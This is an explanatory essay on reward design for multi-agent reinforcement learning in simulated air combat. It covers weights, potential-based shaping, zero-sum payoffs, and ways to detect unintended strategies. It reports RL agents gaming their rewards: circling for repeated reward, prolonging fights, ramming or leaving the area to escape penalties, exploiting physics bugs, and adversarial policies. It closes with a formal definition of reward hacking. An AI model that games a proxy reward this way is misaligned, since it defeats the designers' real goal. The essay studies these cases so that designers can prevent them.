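Most recent air-combat rewards combine geometry with other terms. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* adds a penalty of exp(−m/M) when a missile is approaching, where m is the missile's distance and M is a safety distance. The penalty is close to 0 for a distant missile and rises toward 1 as the missile gets closer. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) keep both formulas in *DRG-MAPPO*, a later paper from the same group, and add a fixed penalty for leaving the combat area. They also reward individual kills and the team's result. They deliberately give no reward for teamwork, such as concentrating fire on one target, and rely on the agent's design to produce it.

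*Light Aircraft Game* (Cao, 2025) describes the rewards in an open air-combat simulator. The position term multiplies a score for orientation by a score for range, so good aim counts for little at a useless distance. Cao describes both scores as negative in bad positions. If both could be negative at once, their product would be positive, and a distant aircraft with an enemy pointing at it would earn a positive reward. Keeping the range score at or above zero avoids this.

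Other designs penalize agents for using up resources. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) rewards an agent for staying behind its opponent and for eliminating it, but penalizes every missile and countermeasure used. *TempFuser* (2023) includes a term for energy, the combination of speed and height that an aircraft can use for manoeuvres. Without such a term, an agent might make a hard turn that improves its aim now but leaves it too slow to continue the fight.

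van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, trained a drone to intercept other drones and then flew it against real targets. Their main dense term rewards closing the distance, as some drone-racing rewards do. Further terms reward keeping the target in the centre of the camera image and penalise losing sight of it, harsh manoeuvres and flying close to a stall.

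| Reward | Position | Threats and safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* | ATA × closeness | Approaching missile | +1000 or −1000 at the end |
| Liu and colleagues | ATA × closeness | Approaching missile, leaving the area | Win or loss, plus kills and deaths |
| Cao | Orientation × range | Flying too low, or low and slow | +200 for a kill, −200 for being shot down or crashing |
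| van Hamersveld and colleagues | Distance closed, target centred in view | Lost target, harsh manoeuvres, near-stall | Bonus for interception, larger if earlier |

To discourage long chases, the interception bonus is proportional to the time remaining, which van Hamersveld and colleagues say removes any incentive to loiter near the target. Each step of waiting reduces the bonus by a fixed amount, so this holds if that amount exceeds the reward the drone can collect by waiting. The same idea would work with the reward of Tasbas and colleagues if a kill ended the fight. With 100 steps left, the bonus for a kill would have to exceed 100 without discounting, or about 63 with γ = 0.99, to give more reward than following with perfect aim until the end.

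The sign of the dense terms also affects whether an agent learns to shorten or prolong a fight. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* uses the negative of the distance and the negative of the aiming angle, so each extra step usually lowers the total reward. This encourages the agent to finish quickly, but it could also teach the agent to crash if crashing ended the episode with too small a penalty. Positive rewards for a good position instead encourage a well-placed agent to prolong the fight.

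### What the weights trade off

Once a reward has several terms, the designer has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. Suppose the reward in the dogfight is

w × (1 − ATA/180) + (1 − w) × (1 − d/1000)

where d is in metres and w is between 0 and 1. The agent can make a hard turn, which leaves its nose 18° off the target but costs speed and lets the distance grow to 600 m. It can also make a gentle turn, which leaves its nose 72° off but closes the distance to 300 m. The angle scores are 0.9 and 0.6, and the distance scores are 0.4 and 0.7.

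| Weight on angle (w) | Hard turn | Gentle turn | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.63 | Hard turn |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Equal |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.67 | Gentle turn |

The right weight depends on which turn wins more fights, which may change with the aircraft, the weapon and the opponent, so geometry cannot determine it. Multiplying the two scores is also a choice, because it favors the gentle turn, with a product of 0.42 compared with 0.36 for the hard turn.

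Weights are also easy to misread when the terms have different scales. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, the result has a weight of 0.3 and position has a weight of 0.4, but a win earns 0.3 × 1000 = 300 points, while the position term adds at most 0.4 per step. Without discounting, an agent would need 750 steps of perfect aim at point-blank range to earn as much as one win.

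The two dense terms are much closer in size. An aircraft aiming at a very close enemy earns nearly 0.4 per step, and a missile about to hit the aircraft subtracts at most 0.3. When both happen at once, the immediate total is still positive, so the main reason to evade is that a hit affects the final result. The paper says only that the weights were chosen empirically and kept fixed in all experiments.

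One way to check such weights is to work out how much of one behaviour earns the same reward as another. Toubman describes an earlier reward by Leuenberger and Wiering that gives up to 0.1 per step for altitude, 5 for each bullet that hits, and −25 for being shot down. Fifty steps at maximum altitude earn as much as one hit, and 250 steps offset the penalty for being shot down.

Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reasoning to set the penalties in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A kill earns between 1 and 2 points, depending on the ammunition left and the angle between the aircraft. An agent loses 2 points for being shot down and 5 for leaving the combat area. The larger penalty is meant to ensure that an agent that makes two kills and then leaves has a negative total, and it does, since the total is at most 4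 − 5 = −1. An agent that is shot down after two kills still ends with between 0 and 2 points, which is a mistake only if two enemy aircraft aren't worth one of the agent's own.

The ammunition term used by Selmonaj and colleagues shows why a designer should also test a formula with a few numbers. They say the term encourages efficiency, but as printed it is the share of ammunition already used, so an agent earns more for a kill after firing more. Using the share still left would reward efficiency.

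Van Hamersveld and colleagues instead fix the maximum reward per step for closing the distance at 1 and set every other weight relative to it. Penalties for serious problems, such as losing sight of the target for a long time or approaching a stall, can exceed 1 and so outweigh any progress towards the target. The reward for keeping the target centred is less than 1, so it influences the approach without dominating it. This makes the intended priorities easy to see, but it does not prove that they lead to the most interceptions.

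*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a simulator for long-range air combat in which the reward is a weighted sum of separate terms, including distance, tracking, altitude, missile evasion, survival and the final result. Setting a weight to zero turns a term off. A built-in tool reports how much each term contributes, so a designer can see whether an agent's return comes mainly from winning or from holding a good position.

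Adding terms to a win-loss reward does not always improve the win rate. Toubman trained pairs of simulated fighters against one scripted opponent, with 150 training runs for each reward in each of four scenarios. A simple reward gave 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A composite reward gave at least 0.75 for a win, with up to 0.25 more for winning quickly and with few missiles. After a loss, it gave up to 0.25 for surviving longer and firing more missiles. The average final win rate was 63.5% with the simple reward and 62.5% with the composite, a difference that was not statistically significant.

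A third reward did better, with a win rate of 71.5%. It scored each missile that reached its target by its probability of destroying the target, so the score did not depend on whether the missile happened to destroy it. That probability was 1 for missiles that had flown up to 50 km and fell to 0 at 80 km. Distance therefore affected the reward only through the chance of a kill, and the designer did not have to choose a separate weight for it. All three rewards arrived only at the end of an encounter, so the comparison did not test dense geometric rewards.

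## Checking whether an added reward changes the solutions of the game

A designer who picks the wrong weights for an added reward can end up training agents for a different game. Potential-based shaping avoids this risk whatever its weights, because the policies that solve the original game also solve the new one. It rewards an agent for changes in its position instead of for the position itself.

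### Paying for changes in position

The designer first chooses a potential, Φ, which gives every state a score. Any of the geometric scores described so far could serve. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the agent uses for its return.

Suppose the dogfight has γ = 0.9 and a potential Φ of 1 when the agent is behind its opponent and 0 everywhere else, and the designer adds Φ itself to the reward at every step instead of using the formula. An agent that gets behind its opponent and stays there forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, counting from the step on which it arrives. If it shoots the opponent down one step after arriving, it collects 1 + 0.9K, where K is the reward for the kill, so the kill is better only if K is more than 10.

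With potential-based shaping, the agent receives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 for arriving behind the opponent and 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 for each further step there. If it follows the opponent forever, the discounted rewards after arrival sum to −0.9, so the total shaping reward is 0. If it kills the opponent, the episode ends, where the potential is 0, so the last step gives −1. The discounted rewards after arrival again sum to −0.9 and cancel the reward for arriving.

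| What the agent does once it is behind | Total if Φ is the reward at every step | Total with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Follows for ever | 10 | 0 |
| Stays for ten steps, then loses the position | 6.5 | 0 |
| Kills the opponent on the next step | 1 + 0.9K | 0.9K |

Any positive reward for the kill is now enough. The agent still gets 0.9 as soon as it reaches a good position, so it can learn that the position is useful before the fight ends. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, compares the same two schemes under the names direct and potential-based reward shaping.

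Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, a shaping reward is safe if an agent gains no net reward from it by leaving a state and returning to it. This is a quick test for any new reward term, and such loops are common in dogfights. A reward for closing the distance fails the test if opening the distance carries no penalty, because an agent can collect it repeatedly by approaching, drifting away and approaching again.

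### Why the end of the episode matters

For an episode of three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out this telescoping sum for an episode of N steps:

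shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The agent cannot influence the first state, so the potential of that state cannot affect its choices. It can influence the last state, so the designer has to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

Grześ shows how nonzero potentials in final states can change the agent's choice. In one example, a final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1000. From a starting potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but the potentials of the states just before the end can then distort the choice in the same way.

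In air combat, designers can easily forget to reset the potential Φ to zero when an episode ends, because a geometric score has a value wherever the aircraft are. Suppose Φ measures closeness and equals 1 at zero distance. If the designer doesn't reset it when the aircraft collide at step N, each aircraft keeps a bonus of γᴺ for ramming the other.

A bonus of this kind can create a new equilibrium. Grześ illustrates this with a small game in which two players receive the same reward. The first player's opening move leads either to a safe branch, worth 9, or to a risky one, where the players get 10 if their next moves match and −10 if they don't. A pair of policies that ends in a mismatch is not an equilibrium, because the first player would do better on the safe branch. If the mismatch state has a large enough potential and the designer does not reset that potential, the mismatch becomes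 the best result for both players.

The rule also applies when a time limit ends an episode. The potential of the final state must then be zero, but the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

An exception applies when the time limit exists only to save computation and the learner adds its own estimate of the return after the cutoff. A value function learned with shaping estimates the future return minus Φ, so the final step should use the state's real potential, which cancels the −Φ in the estimate.

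Resetting the potential to 0 at the end of an episode gives an aircraft no reason to prefer crashing, although the training logs can make it look that way. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the aircraft has a potential of −1 while its opponent is behind it. If it crashes, the shaping reward for the last step is 0 − (−1) = +1. If it keeps flying with the opponent behind it, the shaping reward is −0.9 + 1 = 0.1 per step, and the discounted sum over an endless chase is also 1.

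### From one agent to a game

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential-based shaping preserves a single agent's optimal policy for any potential. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) extended the result to Nash equilibria in games with any number of players, each of whom may have a different potential.

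If the potential Φ is zero when the episode ends, shaping lowers a player's expected return from state s by exactly Φ(s), whatever policies the players use. To check for an equilibrium, we compare a player's expected return under its current policy with its expected return under another policy, starting from the same state. Shaping subtracts the same amount from both, so the comparison doesn't change and the game has the same equilibria with or without shaping.

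Devlin and Kudenko published a similar proof in 2011, while the paper by Lu and colleagues was under review. According to Grześ, their version gives all agents the same potential. In 2012 they extended it to potentials that change over time.

*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on that extension in simulated football. Its potential comes from a model trained on images and text, which scores how well a picture of the pitch matches an instruction, such as to attack cooperatively. A second model changes the instruction during training. The equilibria stay the same whether or not the scores are sensible, although a potential that favoured terrible positions would probably slow learning.

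Both theorems also describe the potential-based form as necessary, but Lu and colleagues prove only that a shaping reward without this form may change the equilibrium of some game. In their example, there are three states, and one player can go from the first to the third either directly or through the second. Suppose the shaping reward is Δ higher for the detour than for the direct route, and the original reward is chosen to be Δ/2 higher for the direct route. With shaping, the detour is better by Δ/2, so the player switches. The other players' actions make no difference, so this is really a single-agent argument.

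The theorem therefore does not show that a given geometric reward changes the solutions of a given dogfight. Suppose an added reward changes a player's total return by at most 0.01, and any departure from a particular equilibrium lowers that player's original return by at least 0.02. That equilibrium remains an equilibrium even if the added reward is not potential-based.

An added reward more easily changes equilibria in which players have to be unpredictable. Suppose an evader goes left or right and a pursuer has to guess which. The pursuer gets +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and the evader gets the opposite. In equilibrium, both choose each direction with equal probability. Now give the pursuer a bonus of 0.2 whenever it turns left. If the evader goes left with probability q, the pursuer expects 2q − 1 + 0.2 from turning left and 1 − 2q from turning right. These are equal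 at q = 0.45, so in the new equilibrium the evader goes left 45% of the time.

The pursuer still turns left half the time, because the evader's rewards have not changed. The bonus goes to the pursuer but changes the evader's behaviour, so a designer who watched only the pursuer would miss the effect. With potential-based shaping, a later reward would cancel the 0.2 bonus, and both players would still turn each way half the time.

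### Rewards for progress

Several of the drone rewards described earlier pay for progress, meaning the old distance to a target minus the new one. Since this rewards a change in position, it looks potential-based, but with discounting it is not quite. Write d for the old distance and d′ for the new one, and let Φ = −d. Potential-based shaping then pays d − γd′, and

d − d′ = (d − γd′) − (1 − γ)d′.

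A progress reward is therefore potential-based shaping minus a charge of (1 − γ) times the new distance at every step.

In an interception, the penalty gives the drone a reason to hurry, which the designer probably wants anyway. In a dogfight, it discourages an aircraft from backing off to regroup. Suppose the reward is 1 per kilometre of progress, γ is 0.99, and an aircraft opens the distance by one kilometre and closes it again 100 steps later. It loses 1 at first and gains only 0.37 after discounting when it returns, a net loss of 0.63. If a win is worth 1, the manoeuvre must greatly improve the aircraft's chances of winning to be worthwhile. With d − γd′, the round trip would earn the same discounted total as holding the original distance.

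Progress rewards also keep the potential at the value set by the final distance when an episode ends, instead of resetting it to zero. This affects the return as if the aircraft had stayed at that distance forever, so an agent cannot avoid the penalty by ending the fight far away.

The same algebra applies to any potential if the designer leaves γ out of the shaping formula. The reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the correct one plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), a small extra reward for being in a good position. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) did this deliberately in *SAT-MARL*, using a simulated factory where up to eight agents carry items between machines. In most of their experiments, they used a discount factor of 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires the two factors to match. Based on one scenario run with matching factors and a final potential of zero, they judged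 that the mismatch had a negligible practical effect in their case.

The factory result may not carry over to a dogfight. The factory agents had a job to finish, whereas an aircraft with a potential of 1 could hold its position for hundreds of steps. At γ = 0.95, the extra reward is 0.05 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 1 over an endless chase, the same as the reward for a win.

A fixed time penalty, which subtracts c from the reward at every step, is equivalent to potential-based shaping with a constant potential of c/(1 − γ), except that the potential does not drop to zero at the end. In a task that never ends, the penalty does not change the solutions. In a fight that can end, it gives both sides a reason to finish early. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 0.01 per step, immediately ending a fight that would otherwise be very long avoids a total discounted penalty of about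 1, again as much as the reward for a win.

### The same equilibria, but different learning

Potential-based shaping is useful because it changes how agents learn, but this can also change what they end up learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, in methods that estimate the return from each action, an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial estimates already include Φ.

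The best starting point for learning would be the value function at equilibrium. Lu and colleagues show that if the potential Φ equals this function, an agent can judge each action from its immediate shaped reward alone, which removes the credit assignment problem. A geometric score only approximates this function, and agents may retain the score's errors if training stops early.

When a game has several equilibria, the starting point can also decide which one the agents reach. In Grześ's game, one equilibrium is worth 10 and another is worth 9. Two untrained agents who move at random on the risky branch match half the time and average 0, so they are likely to settle on the safe branch, which gives 9. A potential that favours the risky branch might keep them there long enough to learn to match, while one that favours the safe branch would make them leave sooner, though neither potential adds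 or removes an equilibrium.

According to Garrido-Merchán, agents that learn separately and with some randomness tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer choice for a player unsure what the others will do, even when another equilibrium gives higher rewards. He also lists impossibility results which mean that agents learning independently may not reach a Nash equilibrium at all. Ritz and colleagues conclude from earlier work that potential-based shaping can improve or worsen performance, depending on the task and the potential.

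The choice between equilibria matters less in a two-player zero-sum game, because all of them give a player the same expected return when the opponent also plays an equilibrium policy. Against a weak opponent, however, one equilibrium policy may win far more often than another.

The theorem allows a potential of any size, but the size matters in practice. If Φ reaches 1000 and a win is worth 1, a 1% error in the learned values is an error of 10, which hides the difference between winning and losing. It is safer to keep the potential on roughly the same scale as the win-loss reward.

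### Keeping the two sides' payoffs opposed

A designer who keeps an ordinary dense reward should also check whether both sides can collect it at once. Suppose each aircraft earns 1 − ATA/180 at every step. Two evenly matched aircraft on opposite sides of a turning circle each have an antenna train angle (ATA) of 90°, so each earns 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.995, each aircraft's discounted total is about 95 over a sixty-second fight. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, both aircraft have a strong reason to keep circling. The Pong agents trained by Tampuu and colleagues similarly kept rallies going once scoring no longer earned a reward.

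Potential-based shaping doesn't create this incentive, even if each aircraft has its own potential. Both may gain at the same step, for example when they turn to face each other, so their rewards at that step need not sum to zero. Over the whole episode, though, the shaping adds only a constant fixed by the starting position, so one aircraft can still raise its return only by lowering the other's.

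Another remedy is to subtract the opponent's reward. OpenAI Five, which played the world champions of the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019, received a reward of 5 for a win and many smaller rewards for things such as gold, experience and damage to buildings. Its designers based the smaller rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledged that the guarantees of that method did not apply. To keep the teams' rewards opposed, they subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward.

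Subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward makes the two teams' totals always sum to zero. Suppose the five heroes on one team earn 20 between them, an average of 4, and the five on the other earn 15, an average of 3. The first team's total becomes 20 − 5 × 3 = 5, and the second team's becomes 15 − 5 × 4 = −5. If both teams collect gold at the same rate, neither gets any net reward for it. In the dogfight, the two circling aircraft would each get 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 per step.

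Subtraction makes the game zero-sum, but the result may still differ from the game the designer wanted. The reward function used by Tasbas and colleagues is already zero-sum except in collisions, yet an agent would still receive more reward for a long chase than for a quick kill.

Subtraction can also make learning noisier, because each agent's reward then depends on the opponent's actions, including mistakes the agent did nothing to cause.

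### A dogfight comparison that favoured separate rewards

Greco's master's thesis, *ACE* (2026), tested a zero-sum and a non-zero-sum reward in the same flight simulator. Two F-16s learned by self-play, each training in turn against a frozen copy of the other. Greco expected a zero-sum reward to discourage "mutual farming", in which both agents collect dense reward without fighting, but also to be harder to learn from.

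The zero-sum version gives each aircraft a score based on angles, range, closing speed and whether the opponent is in its weapon zone, the area where its weapon is effective. One aircraft receives tanh(2 × (own score − opponent's score)), which lies between −1 and 1, and the other receives the negative. A kill earns a bonus, and after a crash one side loses 5000 and the other gains 5000.

In the non-zero-sum version, each aircraft is rewarded separately for good range and aim and penalised for unsafe flying. It also earns 30 for each hit and 250 for destroying the opponent.

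Greco trained pairs of agents in short runs where they could observe the whole situation, then evaluated each pair over ten episodes. Agents trained with the zero-sum reward landed no shots, while those trained with the non-zero-sum reward landed averages of 6.7 and 2.5 per episode. When each agent could observe only its own aircraft, the agents again landed no shots with the zero-sum reward, and averaged 2.5 and 4.0 with the non-zero-sum reward. Greco then chose the non-zero-sum reward for a longer run with full observation, after which one agent landed 15.0 shots per episode and the other 1.7.

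These results show that one reward worked better than another in this simulator. They are weak evidence against zero-sum rewards in general, because the two versions differ in many other ways. The weapon zone extends to 900 m and 15° in the zero-sum version, but to 1,500 m and 30° in the other. The thesis describes gradual damage from hits only for the non-zero-sum version. For the zero-sum version, it describes a single kill condition with an even narrower angle of 12°. The agents that landed no shots may have failed because their shots were harder to make.

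The formula for the zero-sum reward may also have discouraged shooting. An aircraft directly behind its opponent with perfect aim leads by 1.4 on the angle terms alone, which gives a reward of tanh(2.8), or about 0.993. Having the opponent in its weapon zone adds 1.2 to its score but raises the reward only to 0.9999. Apart from the kill bonus, the aircraft has almost no reason to turn a good position into a firing position. A zero-sum reward without the tanh function would avoid this problem.

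Crashes could have added to the difficulty. Under the zero-sum reward, an agent gains 5000 when its opponent flies too low or too high, even if the agent did nothing to cause the error. Under the non-zero-sum reward, a crash changes only the crashing aircraft's reward.

The second reward is closer to zero-sum than its name suggests. An aircraft gets +4 per step for having the opponent in its weapon zone and −4 per step for being in the opponent's. Each hit is worth +30 to one side and −30 to the other, and destruction is worth +250 and −250. At safe altitudes, these combat terms sum to zero across the two sides, but the terms for range, aim and safe flying do not.

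Those remaining terms make mutual farming possible. Two aircraft circling at a safe altitude, 1,200 m apart and each with an antenna train angle of 90°, would both earn about 0.8 per step, or 0.72 after the time penalty. With Greco's discount factor of 0.99, each aircraft's total return over an endless fight would be 72. An aircraft that can win earns far more by attacking, but two equally matched aircraft would do better on average by circling. In the long training run, the agents did not settle into this pattern, perhaps because one had become much stronger than the other.

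Greco used a single random seed, so the results do not show how much outcomes would vary across repeated training runs. In the first non-zero-sum test, the stronger agent averaged 6.7 shots with a standard deviation of 7.5. Shots landed on a training partner are also a poor measure of skill, since a weak partner is easy to hit, and the thesis reports no matches between an agent trained on one reward and an agent trained on the other. A cleaner experiment would keep the non-zero-sum reward and its weapon zone, subtract the opponent's reward in half of the training runs, and change nothing else.

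## Finding the unintended strategies a reward pays for

Greco worried about mutual farming before training any agents. A designer can check every term of a reward for similar problems by asking four questions, most of which need only a little arithmetic to answer.

| Question about the term | What to calculate |
|---|---|
| What repeats it? | The total reward from a loop that ends where it began |
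| What prolongs it? | The reward for 100 more steps, compared with the reward for finishing now |
| What lets the agent escape it? | The cost of ending the episode or leaving the contest, compared with the cost of staying in a bad position |
| What can the opponent do about it? | The reward if the opponent runs away, fights back or collects the same reward |

### Repeating a reward

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. As the story is usually told, the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles. Each lap of a circle 40 m across takes the bicycle about 40 m closer to the goal and then 40 m back. At 1 point per metre of approach, 25 laps earn as much as riding all the way to the goal,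 and further laps earn more.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case from a boat-racing video game, where the boat circled, collecting power-ups, instead of following the track. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* suggests that a very small amount of feedback on the agent's behaviour might have prevented this.

Designers can easily make the same mistake when setting rewards for a dogfight. Suppose an aircraft earns 5 points each time it enters a firing position. If it leaves and re-enters every three seconds, it can earn 100 points in a sixty-second fight. An aircraft that enters once and fires earns 5 points plus the reward for a kill. Subtracting 5 points whenever the aircraft leaves the position cancels the gain from re-entering.

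### Prolonging an episode

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions a Pong agent that learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. Its reward came from a learned model, so this problem can occur with learned rewards as well as handwritten formulas.

Agents can also waste time even when doing so earns them no extra reward. Wilson, Menzies and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*, trained two agents to defend a ship's simulated control network against a scripted attacker. The defenders win once no equipment is infected or isolated from the network, lose if the attacker infects critical machinery, and draw if neither happens within 50 steps.

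One version of the reward consisted only of penalties at the end of the episode, based on the equipment infected and the state in which the defenders left the network. The defenders learned to win almost every time, but took about 10 steps. A second version added a penalty for actions, which was larger on badly infected equipment, and a score for the result. Those defenders learned to win more slowly, but eventually needed an average of only 3.18 steps. Wilson and colleagues describe the first pair of defenders as "lazy" because they took more actions than they needed.

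The first pair's reward gave it no incentive to act quickly, and discounting may even have encouraged delay. The second reward added two terms at once, so the experiment does not show which one made the defenders faster. Both pairs won nearly every episode, so the extra actions matter only if the ship's operators care about speed or disruption. They probably do, since isolating equipment takes it out of service.

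### Escaping a penalty

An agent may end an episode to avoid further penalties, and the reward used by Tasbas and colleagues gives it an incentive to do so by ramming. If it cannot end the episode, it may still be able to leave the contest. Pan and colleagues cite a hide-and-seek case in which hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly when leaving the play area was not penalised. Baker and colleagues discouraged this with a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

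The size and timing of such a penalty matter. Getting out of sight raised the hiders' reward by 2 per step, so five steps out of sight would offset a one-time penalty of 10. The seekers could act for 144 steps, so without discounting, a one-time penalty would have to exceed 288 to rule out escape in every case. A smaller penalty can work if the agent receives it at every step outside.

### What the opponent can do

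The RoboMaster AI Challenge is a contest in which teams of two robots shoot at each other in a small arena. Zhang and Rosendo (2019), in *Tactical Reward Shaping*, wanted both of their robots to attack the same enemy, because two robots should beat one identical robot. Their first reward was

−(distance to the target) / (arena length + arena width).

A robot trained with this reward took the shortest path to its target, even though this led it close past the second enemy, which could attack it. The formula measured the distance to one opponent and did not account for what the other could do.

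Zhang and Rosendo then added a term to keep the robot away from the second enemy:

−(distance to the second enemy) / (attack range).

The printed formula has the wrong sign, because the reward rises as the robot gets closer to the enemy it should avoid. The trained robot took a safer path, so the code probably differed from the formula.

Changing the sign would create another problem. The simulated arena measured 32 by 20 cells, so moving one cell closer to the target is worth 1/52, or about 0.02. If the attack range is 10 cells, moving one cell further from the second enemy is worth 0.1. The robot would gain reward by retreating five cells from its target to get one cell further from the second enemy. The opposing team could then protect either robot by keeping the two together. A penalty that applies only within the attack range would avoid this.

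The test matches ended as soon as either team had two robots attacking one enemy. That position is only a stand-in for winning, and an opponent might exploit it by using one robot as bait. A conventional path-planning program with the same goal reached the position in 89–94% of matches, compared with 13–24% for the trained agents. The agents' poor results therefore came at least partly from the learning method, not just from the choice of goal.

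### Tactics at the AlphaDogfight Trials

The AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 contest organised for the US defence research agency DARPA, show why a claim that the reward caused an agent's strange tactic needs evidence. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated fighter aircraft (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). The winner, from Heron Systems, beat the other finalist 16–4 and then a human F-16 pilot 5–0.

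Heron's program made accurate frontal gun attacks and scored quick kills at the merge, the moment two approaching aircraft meet. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* calls the strategy "hyper-aggressive" and reports 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs. *AI Versus Ace* adds that the contest allowed only nose guns and Heron's program flew very close to its opponents and shot from unusual angles.

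The scoring could have encouraged these attacks. If mutual destruction scores no worse than a draw, a head-on pass gives equal opponents even odds and favors the better shooter. But DeMay and colleagues give neither the scoring formula nor Heron's reward, so this link is conjecture. They do note that the programs had unrealistically perfect information about the state of the fight, which would make a head-on shot much easier to aim, whatever the reward. Retraining the program with the same reward but noisy sensors would help separate the two explanations.

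The crashes are just as hard to interpret. One of the four finalists crashed three times in a day, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Its designers may have set the crash penalty too low, or the program may have flown badly.

DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping can encourage behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game, but they do not connect this general risk to any tactic in the tournament.

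### Surprises when the reward measures the goal

Hide-and-seek shows that a reward tied directly to the goal can also produce strange behaviour. After about 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to bring a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes as well. Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end once the hiders learned to lock the ramps.

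The agents also exploited other small errors in the physics. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

Other agents exploit weaknesses in the opponent. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new agents, called adversaries, against simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. These robots, the victims, did not learn any further. An adversary received a reward only at the end of the episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victim.

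In the game between a runner and a blocker, the adversarial blocker fell to the ground and never stood up, yet it won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It won without touching the runner, because the runner's policy responded badly when it observed the blocker's contorted body.

Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, but the normal blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to confuse the runner.

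Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner. This change in tactics suggests the extra training had fixed the original confusion but left a different weakness.

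### Wrong reward, flawed simulator or weak opponent

A designer needs to know which of these faults is present, because each needs a different remedy. If a behaviour earns a high reward but does badly on the real goal, as with the circling bicycle, the reward is wrong. If the behaviour achieves the goal but stops working once the physics is corrected, the simulator is wrong. Box surfing, for example, would probably stop working if agents needed a foothold to push themselves along.

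If the behaviour works only against particular opponents, the opponents are weak. Gleave and colleagues found an example in sumo wrestling, where an agent that falls over loses at once. Their adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than normal opponents did.

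Penalising an unintended strategy can hide the weakness it exploits. A penalty for lying down would have stopped the blocker from doing so, but the runner would have been just as easy to confuse. The blocker's reward was correct, and its behaviour revealed a weakness in the runner that self-play had not exposed.

Sometimes an unintended strategy depends on both a bug and a poorly chosen reward. Pan and colleagues trained agents to fly a plane in the video game *Riverraid*, with a reward for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game continued to run. Fixing the bug would stop this, and so would using the game score as the reward, because a plane that doesn't move passes no checkpoints. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) puts exploited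 bugs and poorly chosen stand-in rewards in separate categories of reward hacking, but the stationary plane belongs in both.

### When a stand-in reward cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition for a stand-in, or proxy, reward to be safe. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

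J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Changing from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no pair of policies has this property, the rewards are unhackable.

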